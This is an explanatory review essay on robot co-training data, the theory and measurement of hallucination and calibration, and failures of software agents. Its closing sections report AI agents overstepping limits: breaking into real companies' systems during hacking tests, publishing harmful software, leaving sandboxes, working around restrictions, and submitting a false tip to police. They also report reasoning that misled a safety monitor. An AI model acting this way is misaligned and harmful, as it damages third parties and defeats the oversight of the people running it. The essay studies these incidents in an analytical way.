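Demonstrations of robots attempting new tasks, such as Physical Intelligence's air fryer demonstration, rarely isolate what made the attempts possible. A second Toyota study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), does this better by comparing 89 robot models trained on different mixtures of data, using 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones.

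The baseline started from a pretrained VLM and learned only from the institute's robot data. The other models started from the same VLM but also learned from web-style pictures and questions, written descriptions of robot movements, videos of people, or data from other robots. The comparison therefore measures the effect of continued broad training, not of the original pretraining.

Most of the additions helped on unfamiliar tasks, but none made a significant difference on familiar ones. The model that combined all the useful kinds of data succeeded in 72.6% of trials on new simulated tasks, a reported improvement of 36.4% over the baseline. With real arms, it completed an average of 69.4% of the steps in tests of following instructions, a reported improvement of 45.3%. Those tests included 52 objects absent from the institute's robot data. Keeping the pictures and questions in the mixture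 until the end of training helped with recognising such objects.

The new simulated tasks used familiar objects and surroundings. Some required the robot to recombine skills it already had or to work out which items were "red food". The tasks provide little evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The Toyota researchers also examined the VLMs inside their robot models. Training on robot data alone had eroded the VLM's representations of pictures and language, while the useful mixtures had preserved them. This supports the explanation that the GrinningFace robot had lost much of its knowledge of emojis, rather than failing to use it.

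Latent actions improved recognition in GrinningFace. In the Toyota study, they helped when robot data were scarce, but the benefit faded as the researchers added more. Discrete movement tokens helped little in either study.

Broad training also improved the movements themselves, which one would not have expected from RT-2's results. The Toyota researchers fine-tuned their best model on three long real-world tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and it completed 90.2% of the steps on average. The baseline and a model without any pretraining did worse, mostly because they lacked precision. For example, they often failed to line up a cap with its bottle. However, the training mixture included 1,150 hours of data from other robots, so the improvement may not have come from web knowledge.

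Another approach avoids forgetting by leaving the VLM unchanged. In *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a general model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, uses a set of tools to steer a simulated arm. It chooses where the gripper should go, gets a preview of the result, and revises the plan before the arm moves. Ordinary planning software calculates the joint movements.

The researchers tested it on LIBERO-Pro, which takes familiar robot tasks and either swaps the objects' positions or changes the task. The system succeeded 28.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. When only the positions changed, it averaged about 32% and π0.5 about 25%. Most of its lead came from the changed tasks, where it averaged about 26% and π0.5 under 1%. That fits the idea that π0.5 had learned to repeat tasks more than to follow instructions. But the systems differ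 in too many ways to attribute the gap to π0.5's action training alone. For example, Gemini used a motion planner and exact 3D information from the simulator.

General knowledge alone was not enough for good performance. The success rate rose to 75.6% when the system could consult written and illustrated procedures that other AI agents had prepared from demonstrations of different tasks. The procedures covered details such as which part of an object to touch first and what to check before letting go. The system succeeded 68.9% of the time when the 3D scene was reconstructed from ordinary camera images instead of taken from the simulator.

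The tools also mattered. The same Gemini model scored only 6.7% with an earlier interface that had no previews or close-up views. A much smaller VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 1.7% when it took over the main controls in the new interface. After training on 112 successful runs by Gemini, it reached 43.3% from starting positions it hadn't seen.

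## Rarely seen facts and stated confidence

Unlike a photograph or a patient's story, a question about an obscure fact usually contains no evidence to correct a model's expectations, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. If it never learned the answer, it should say that it doesn't know.

Models often guess at facts they haven't learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

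### How learning to predict text leads to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model should make such errors even if its training text contains no mistakes. They give the example of a sentence about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to treat them as fairly likely. But any such sentence the model makes up will almost certainly be false.

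Kalai and Vempala call facts like this, including birthdays, arbitrary because nobody can work them out from other facts. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often a model will meet an arbitrary fact it has never seen. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. So the chance that the next birthday will be new to the model is also about 20%.

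If a model has never read about a person, every date looks equally likely to be their birthday, and a guess is right about once in 365 tries. A base model will usually give a date anyway, because it imitates its training text, which usually states a date when it mentions a birthday. It should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong, which is the share that appear exactly once in that text. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate the number of unseen ones, and the model may well get them right.

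The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers that it rates above a certain probability with how often those answers occur in the training text.

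For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about s, so this minimum is nearly exact.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to all its favoured answers, scaling down those probabilities would make it better at predicting the training text, so training pushes the model to scale them down.

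The proof turns a language model into a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and false otherwise. The model's error rate when generating answers must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true and false statements. Producing a true answer is therefore at least as hard as recognising one, and the model has no way to recognise the right date for a birthday that wasn't in its training data.

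### Repeated facts, learnable rules and declining to answer

The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala point out that these include most references to books and articles, since publications are usually mentioned in several places. Models still invent references, and lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist were fined $5,000, so these errors must have another cause. One possibility is that the model is too small to store everything in its training text.

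The theorem also doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. Models do get such facts wrong, but a better model can avoid these mistakes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and reliably counted one.

A model can also avoid the theorem's minimum error rate by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates ordinary text poorly, so its δ is large and the theorem no longer gives a meaningful minimum error rate. The theorem therefore applies to well-calibrated base models, and post-training can change their behaviour.

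Broad pretraining isn't the cause of these errors either, because the theorem holds for any method of learning from examples, however narrow. A model trained on less text would learn fewer birthdays. But more text might not lower the error rate much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows, because new text adds obscure facts as well as repeating old ones.

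Another argument that hallucinations are inevitable uses the theory of computation to show that one can define a set of right answers for which every possible language model gets infinitely many questions wrong. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply that infinitely many questions can still be a vanishingly small share of those people ask. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone will ask one. The researchers prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes.

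This answers the argument from computation, but not the one about facts seen only once, which Suzuki and colleagues leave outside their scope. They describe Kalai and Vempala's result as one about training data that differ from the real world. That isn't quite right, because Kalai and Vempala assume that the data match the world and that the model has seen too few examples.

The two results are compatible. If the training text repeated every fact that people were likely to ask about, few facts would appear only once, and the minimum error rate would fall towards zero. But Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about language that would let a model work out one answer from another, so "enough" data must cover nearly every question people are likely to ask. No collection does that for obscure birthdays.

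### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. If two models know the same facts and only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses will get the higher score.

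Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score below an answer with some errors. The nine include SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, so the same incentive could discourage agents from reporting an obstacle. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search fails.

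Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the rule in the question. The test names a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a 60% chance, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline and take the zero.

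Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers, and earlier hallucination tests did too. Kalai and colleagues want the major benchmarks to adopt these penalties, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent leaderboard rewards guessing. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't show by experiment that models would hallucinate less if the scoring changed.

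### Calibration before and after post-training

Early evidence that post-training affects confidence came from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. The base model was well calibrated, but post-training made its calibration noticeably worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this on six newer open-weight models. It compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which was post-trained to follow users' requests. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The paper measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave to the letters A to D.

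They ran the instruction-tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks who wrote each message. The table shows expected calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 38 | 42 |
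| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 22 | 25 |

On average, calibration error rose from 6 points to 19 after instruction tuning and to 22 with the chat format, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. The two models in each pair share the same pretraining, so most of the miscalibration must come from what the developers did afterwards. Broad pretraining produced fairly reliable probabilities here, much as it improved the calibration of image classifiers.

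Ordinary users never see those probabilities. When the researchers instead asked the models to state a percentage in words, even the base models were off by an average of 39 points, compared with 61 for the instruction-tuned models in chat format. These errors are probably larger than they would be in normal use, because the models had to rate all four options, three of which were wrong. But they show that a base model can have well-calibrated probabilities without being able to state them accurately.

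The study also found that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. The researchers showed a model the same answer either in its own earlier message or in the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to come from the model, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total was between about 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the model's own.

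GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. This is the reverse of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since the questions about percentages used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Still, the finding suggests an easy precaution, which is to paste a model's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be right.

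Post-training can also improve calibration if developers reward it. *CALIBER* describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the model states its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. Besides the usual reward for a right answer, it earns

1 − (confidence before − share of attempts that were right)²

and

1 − (confidence after − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a problem in 3 attempts out of 10, its ideal confidence beforehand is 30% every time, while its ideal confidence afterwards depends on whether that particular attempt succeeded. The reward for right answers has to stay, because otherwise the model could do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

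This cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error on mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that prompts for confidence only once. Accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best result. Calibration also improved on trivia questions, which were unlike the training problems.

### Overconfidence on obscure facts

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) turned the penalty t/(1 − t) into a score that covers every threshold at once. They suppose that someone uses a model's answer whenever its stated confidence s is at least t, and average the points over all values of t from 0 to 1. A right answer then scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at 50% confidence and 3.6 points at 99%. A model that always declines scores zero.

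All 12 models tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, scored below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. A score below zero means that users would have done better to ignore the model. Calibration errors on SimpleQA ranged from 49 to 84 percentage points. On questions from medical licensing exams, the same models all scored above zero, with calibration errors of 3 to 14 points.

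GPT-4o's good calibration on the medical questions may reflect little more than a tendency to give high confidence whatever the question. It answered 21% of SimpleQA questions correctly with a calibration error of 71 points, so its average confidence must have been about 92%. It answered 91% of the medical questions correctly. A model that gave 92% confidence for every answer would have about the same calibration error as GPT-4o on both tests.

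Wu and colleagues found that asking a model for three possible answers, with a probability for each, reduced the overconfidence. Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. They also tried recalibration, which uses a separate set of questions to learn how far to lower a model's stated confidence. This cut Llama's calibration error from 68 points to under 2 and raised its score to 0.02.

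That score is still barely better than declining every question. Llama was right 19.4% of the time, and by the formula, stating 19.4% confidence in every answer would also earn about 0.02. So recalibration mostly brought the system's stated confidence in line with how often the model is wrong on this kind of question, and gave users little help in telling which answers to believe.

### ConfidenceBench

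Newer models did better in *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026). The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and asked 15 models for an answer to each and the probability that it was right. A quarter of the questions are calculations, and another quarter are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns a mug over. A third group asks for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The rest have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

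The main measure is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)². Lower scores are better, and random guessing with a calibrated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. The table shows some of the results.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 8.6 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 5.3 |
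| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.117 | 76.6% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 34.4 |

The human comparison is weak because it uses only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute for each question. The volunteer and the two best models had about the same Brier score. But the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, and the volunteer had a lower calibration error than every model.

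Five of the 15 models scored worse than honest random guessing. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same generation, and each new version of Claude Opus improved on the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last by a wide margin, even though it was one of Google's newest models.

The models handled the unknowable questions well, usually stating about 25% confidence, and even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them. Flash-Lite was most overconfident on the physical situations and the words from books. A question about a Madrid kiosk is obviously unanswerable, but a model may have read a book and still not remember the word it is asked for. Facts seen only once are more like the book questions, because nothing in the question indicates that the model doesn't know the answer.

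### Medical questions with the right answer removed

A patient's record often leaves out something important, so a medical model also needs to recognise when it can't answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

They first added warnings that some clinical details might be missing. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed much. GPT-5 was 83% accurate and 81% confident without a warning, and 84% accurate and 80% confident with the strongest one. The warnings were false, since the questions were still complete and the models answered them equally well. GPT-5 was therefore right to stay as confident as before, although the researchers treat the models' steady confidence as a failure to take uncertainty into account. Mistral-7B was overconfident with or without a warning,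 since it was about 98% confident and right only half the time.

In the other part of the study, the researchers replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows how often each model chose that option, and how often it gave a wrong answer with high confidence (about 80% or more) before and after the change.

| Model | Confident and wrong, original questions | Confident and wrong, right answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
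|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 42% | 37% |
| Llama-3 8B | 22% | 83% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 76% | 24% |

These results don't show how models respond to missing facts about a patient, because the researchers removed the correct answer from the options and left the question intact. A model with the relevant knowledge could still have worked out the answer, but the right response, "None of the above", wasn't available. This partly explains the low figures in the last column.

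The confident wrong answers are harder to excuse, because a model that has learned the right answer should have little confidence in the other options when the right one is missing. GPT-5 did this to some extent. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, although it seldom chose the new option. Llama-3's confidence rose from 91% to 97%.

### Knowledge and abstention in the newest models

The best current evidence on whether models decline to answer when they should comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). This test, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics. Its overall score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and doesn't change when the model declines. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. The score ranges from −100 to 100.

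The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, and its overall score is 50.

On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. When these two models can't answer a question correctly, they almost always decline to guess. On SimpleQA, by contrast, older models guessed with great confidence.

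In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 44. Some of the rise in accuracy may come from changes to the test. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, adds others, and corrects some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third on the current version with 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B, another tiny model, had the lowest rate in the earlier results, 1%. Models of that size can't hold many obscure facts, so they must be declining most of the questions. Knowing facts and knowing when to decline are therefore largely separate skills. More pretraining should help with knowing facts, but a model needs very little knowledge to learn when to decline.

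Leaderboards have also begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. The main index from Artificial Analysis now gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and declines the rest. If it instead guessed on 100 of the questions it had declined and got 20 right, its accuracy would rise by 2 points, but its hallucination rate would go from zero to 17%. If the index is a simple weighted average, the guesses would add 0.2 points to the model's score for accuracy and subtract 0.8 for hallucination.

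A smaller index from Artificial Analysis (2026), for models that specialise in making decisions, bases its main score on confidence as well as accuracy, so a confident wrong answer earns less than a hesitant one. It also lets models decline to answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know" in 2025.

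## Software agents when a task goes off its usual course

A software agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action, often hundreds of times before a person looks at its work. If it misjudges its situation early on, it may base every later step on that mistake, whereas a chatbot that guesses a birthday wrongly has made a single mistake that the user can check.

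### How errors build up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps.

Error recovery changes this a great deal. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the chance becomes

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))ⁿ

Over 100 steps, an agent that repairs half of its errors has a 61% chance of success, and one that repairs nine in ten has a 90% chance. Agents that finish very long tasks must therefore repair most of their errors or make very few. One run described below lasted 1,881 actions. An agent would have to be more than 99.96% reliable at each step to have an even chance of getting that far without a mistake.

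The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. A mistyped file name usually produces an error message, so the agent can fix it, but a misunderstanding of what the task allows may produce no message and lead to dozens of further errors. When errors cluster like this, more runs finish without errors than the formula predicts, but the runs that do go wrong contain more of them.

### Clinical agents that stop asking

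Some agents go wrong because they stop looking for information too soon. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request each item of information one at a time, whereas most medical benchmarks provide everything needed at the start. Each case had three rounds, covering the first appointment, the first week in hospital and long-term treatment planning.

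The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. The models retrieved about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when several retrieved just one or two items before giving a diagnosis. They often left genetic results unread, although the choice of treatment depended on them.

Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher (correlation 0.69). That doesn't prove asking for more would raise a particular model's score, because a more capable model may both ask better questions and reason better about the answers.

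The models also had trouble recovering from a poor first diagnosis. When it was wrong or only partly right, the final diagnosis was fully right 34.4% of the time. Recovery varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of its 14.

Braitsch and colleagues attribute much of this to anchoring, or sticking to a first impression. Their figures only partly support this, because the last round also set a higher standard. About half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round no longer counted as fully right in the third, usually because the model named the right disease but not its exact subtype. In one case, most models correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to acute leukaemia but still lost marks because their classification was incomplete.

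The researchers suggest that training may be partly responsible, since models learn mostly from cases that already include all the results. This would be a problem with the training data unrelated to how many diseases it covers. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and they also note that models tend to use information less well as a conversation gets longer.

### Tests that reached real systems

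Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. They didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to touch.

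In three of the incidents, the exercise had already gone off course. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed. It then broke into a machine unrelated to the test. In another incident, the test environment shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours, and the model then attacked a neighbouring system. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the right target for about 1,800 actions without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked that instead.

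Anthropic considers the fourth incident the most worrying. Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet within about 30 actions and eventually published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model generally described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

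### Evidence that the model explained away

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was working on real systems, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

The comparison is a little unfair because the fresh copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. But by Bayes' rule, enough evidence should overcome even a strong expectation. If the instruction made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds back to about even. Mythos 5 saw far more than ten signs, but they weren't independent,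 since a very good replica would have produced many of them too.

Another experiment suggests that the model's expectation wasn't the main reason it carried on. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added clearer signs that the systems were real, and let the model continue many times. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. This recognition-action gap resembles the one in driving models that write that the car should stop and then plan too little braking.

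Telling the model explicitly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from carrying out its original plan, but in 22% of the reruns it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminders became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it had read was a message saying that only the systems named in the task were allowed. It stopped in only 40% when three more of its own turns followed the message. A long run contains hundreds of turns, so a single instruction at the start may have little influence by the end.

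Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor, a second AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

Anthropic then built simulated tests to see how often other models would behave this way. One was a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. In another, the model had an ordinary programming or data task that it couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The right response in both tests was to stop. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the first test and how often it tried to cross the boundary in the second.

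| Model | Harmful action in hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking exercise, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Greater ability doesn't seem to cause this behavior, because Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable model it compared, never tried to leave the sandbox.

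These rates are probably much higher than they would be in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do on a real network. Still, Mythos 5 had been just as ready to call its surroundings simulated when they were real.

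A third test recreated part of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never did, which is good evidence that later training alone can produce this kind of behaviour.

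### Instructions, post-training or pretraining

In July, Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the events mainly as operational failures in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blames two faults in the models: recklessness and biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue).

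Faulty instructions still explain much of the behaviour, especially for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In reruns, a record showing that the company was long established barely changed how often the model kept interacting with the company's systems (67%, against 69% without the record). A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator cut it to zero.

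When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up without such an instruction, so a working exit command might have prevented that incident.

Instructions explain less of what Mythos 5 did, since it often carried on after both reminders and evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the same model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain every such incident.

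Post-training is a more likely source of the misleading prior than web text. Many of Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks take place in simulations, and the company suspects that its models have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. Most of these episodes involved computer tasks, some of which were faulty because the intended solution wasn't available. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training doesn't appear to have rewarded it consistently.

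The most useful evidence comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that had the same pretraining and the same first half of reinforcement learning. One was then trained on extra tasks in which a legitimate obstacle blocked the way and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic scored both versions for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The version with the extra tasks averaged about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, in part because employees found the model without them much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

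Post-training can reduce the problem, but its origin is less clear, and Anthropic found no single root cause. The starting point shared by both versions scored about 5.2, worse than either, and both pretraining and earlier post-training could have contributed. Results from newer models don't make the origin clearer. Opus 5 improved from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, while Mythos 5.1 was already at about 1.9 early on.

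### A false tip to the police

Agents can also misbehave in tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data or on their own tools. The company found minimal real-world impact and considers these incidents much less serious than the earlier ones.

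But they may be closer to everyday use. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms among the kinds of work the detailed examples came from. In September, Anthropic had judged the more serious behaviour unlikely to arise in ordinary use.

Anthropic calls most of the October behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that this means Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. A likely cause is reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks, much as ordinary test scoring rewards guessing.

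The best-known incident doesn't fit this description well, because nothing had blocked the model. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

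According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the message began "I may have information regarding this case." The writer then claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

The loose instructions help explain why the model submitted a form, but not why it wrote what it did. Witnesses who saw someone "matching the description" are common in news reports and crime fiction, so the model may have filled the box with what people usually write there. If so, the wording came from pretraining, though nobody has tested this. Either way, post-training should have taught the model not to send invented evidence to the police.

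The website had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, and it is changing its training. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, the company also thinks clearer limits in the test instructions might have prevented some of the October incidents. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so clearer test instructions won't solve the whole problem.

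### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

The worst of these failures may be too rare to appear in tests before release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a harmful response to one prompt in 100 million, which a test of a million prompts would probably miss.

They build on a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2025. Instead of counting failures, the method gives every test input a risk score for how close the model came to failing, such as the probability of a harmful response. It then fits a straight line to the highest scores:

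log S(x) ≈ ax + b

where S(x) is the share of inputs that score above x. To forecast the highest score among n inputs, researchers find the point on the line where this share is 1/n:

forecast = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose 1 in 100 inputs scores above 2 and 1 in 1,000 scores above 3. Each further point then makes a score ten times rarer, so the highest score forecast for a million inputs is about 6.

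The line gives a good forecast only if the rarest inputs follow the same pattern as the ones in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast error has several parts. Random noise usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the highest scores don't follow a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when actual use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. The line then describes only the other inputs, and the forecast can be far too low.

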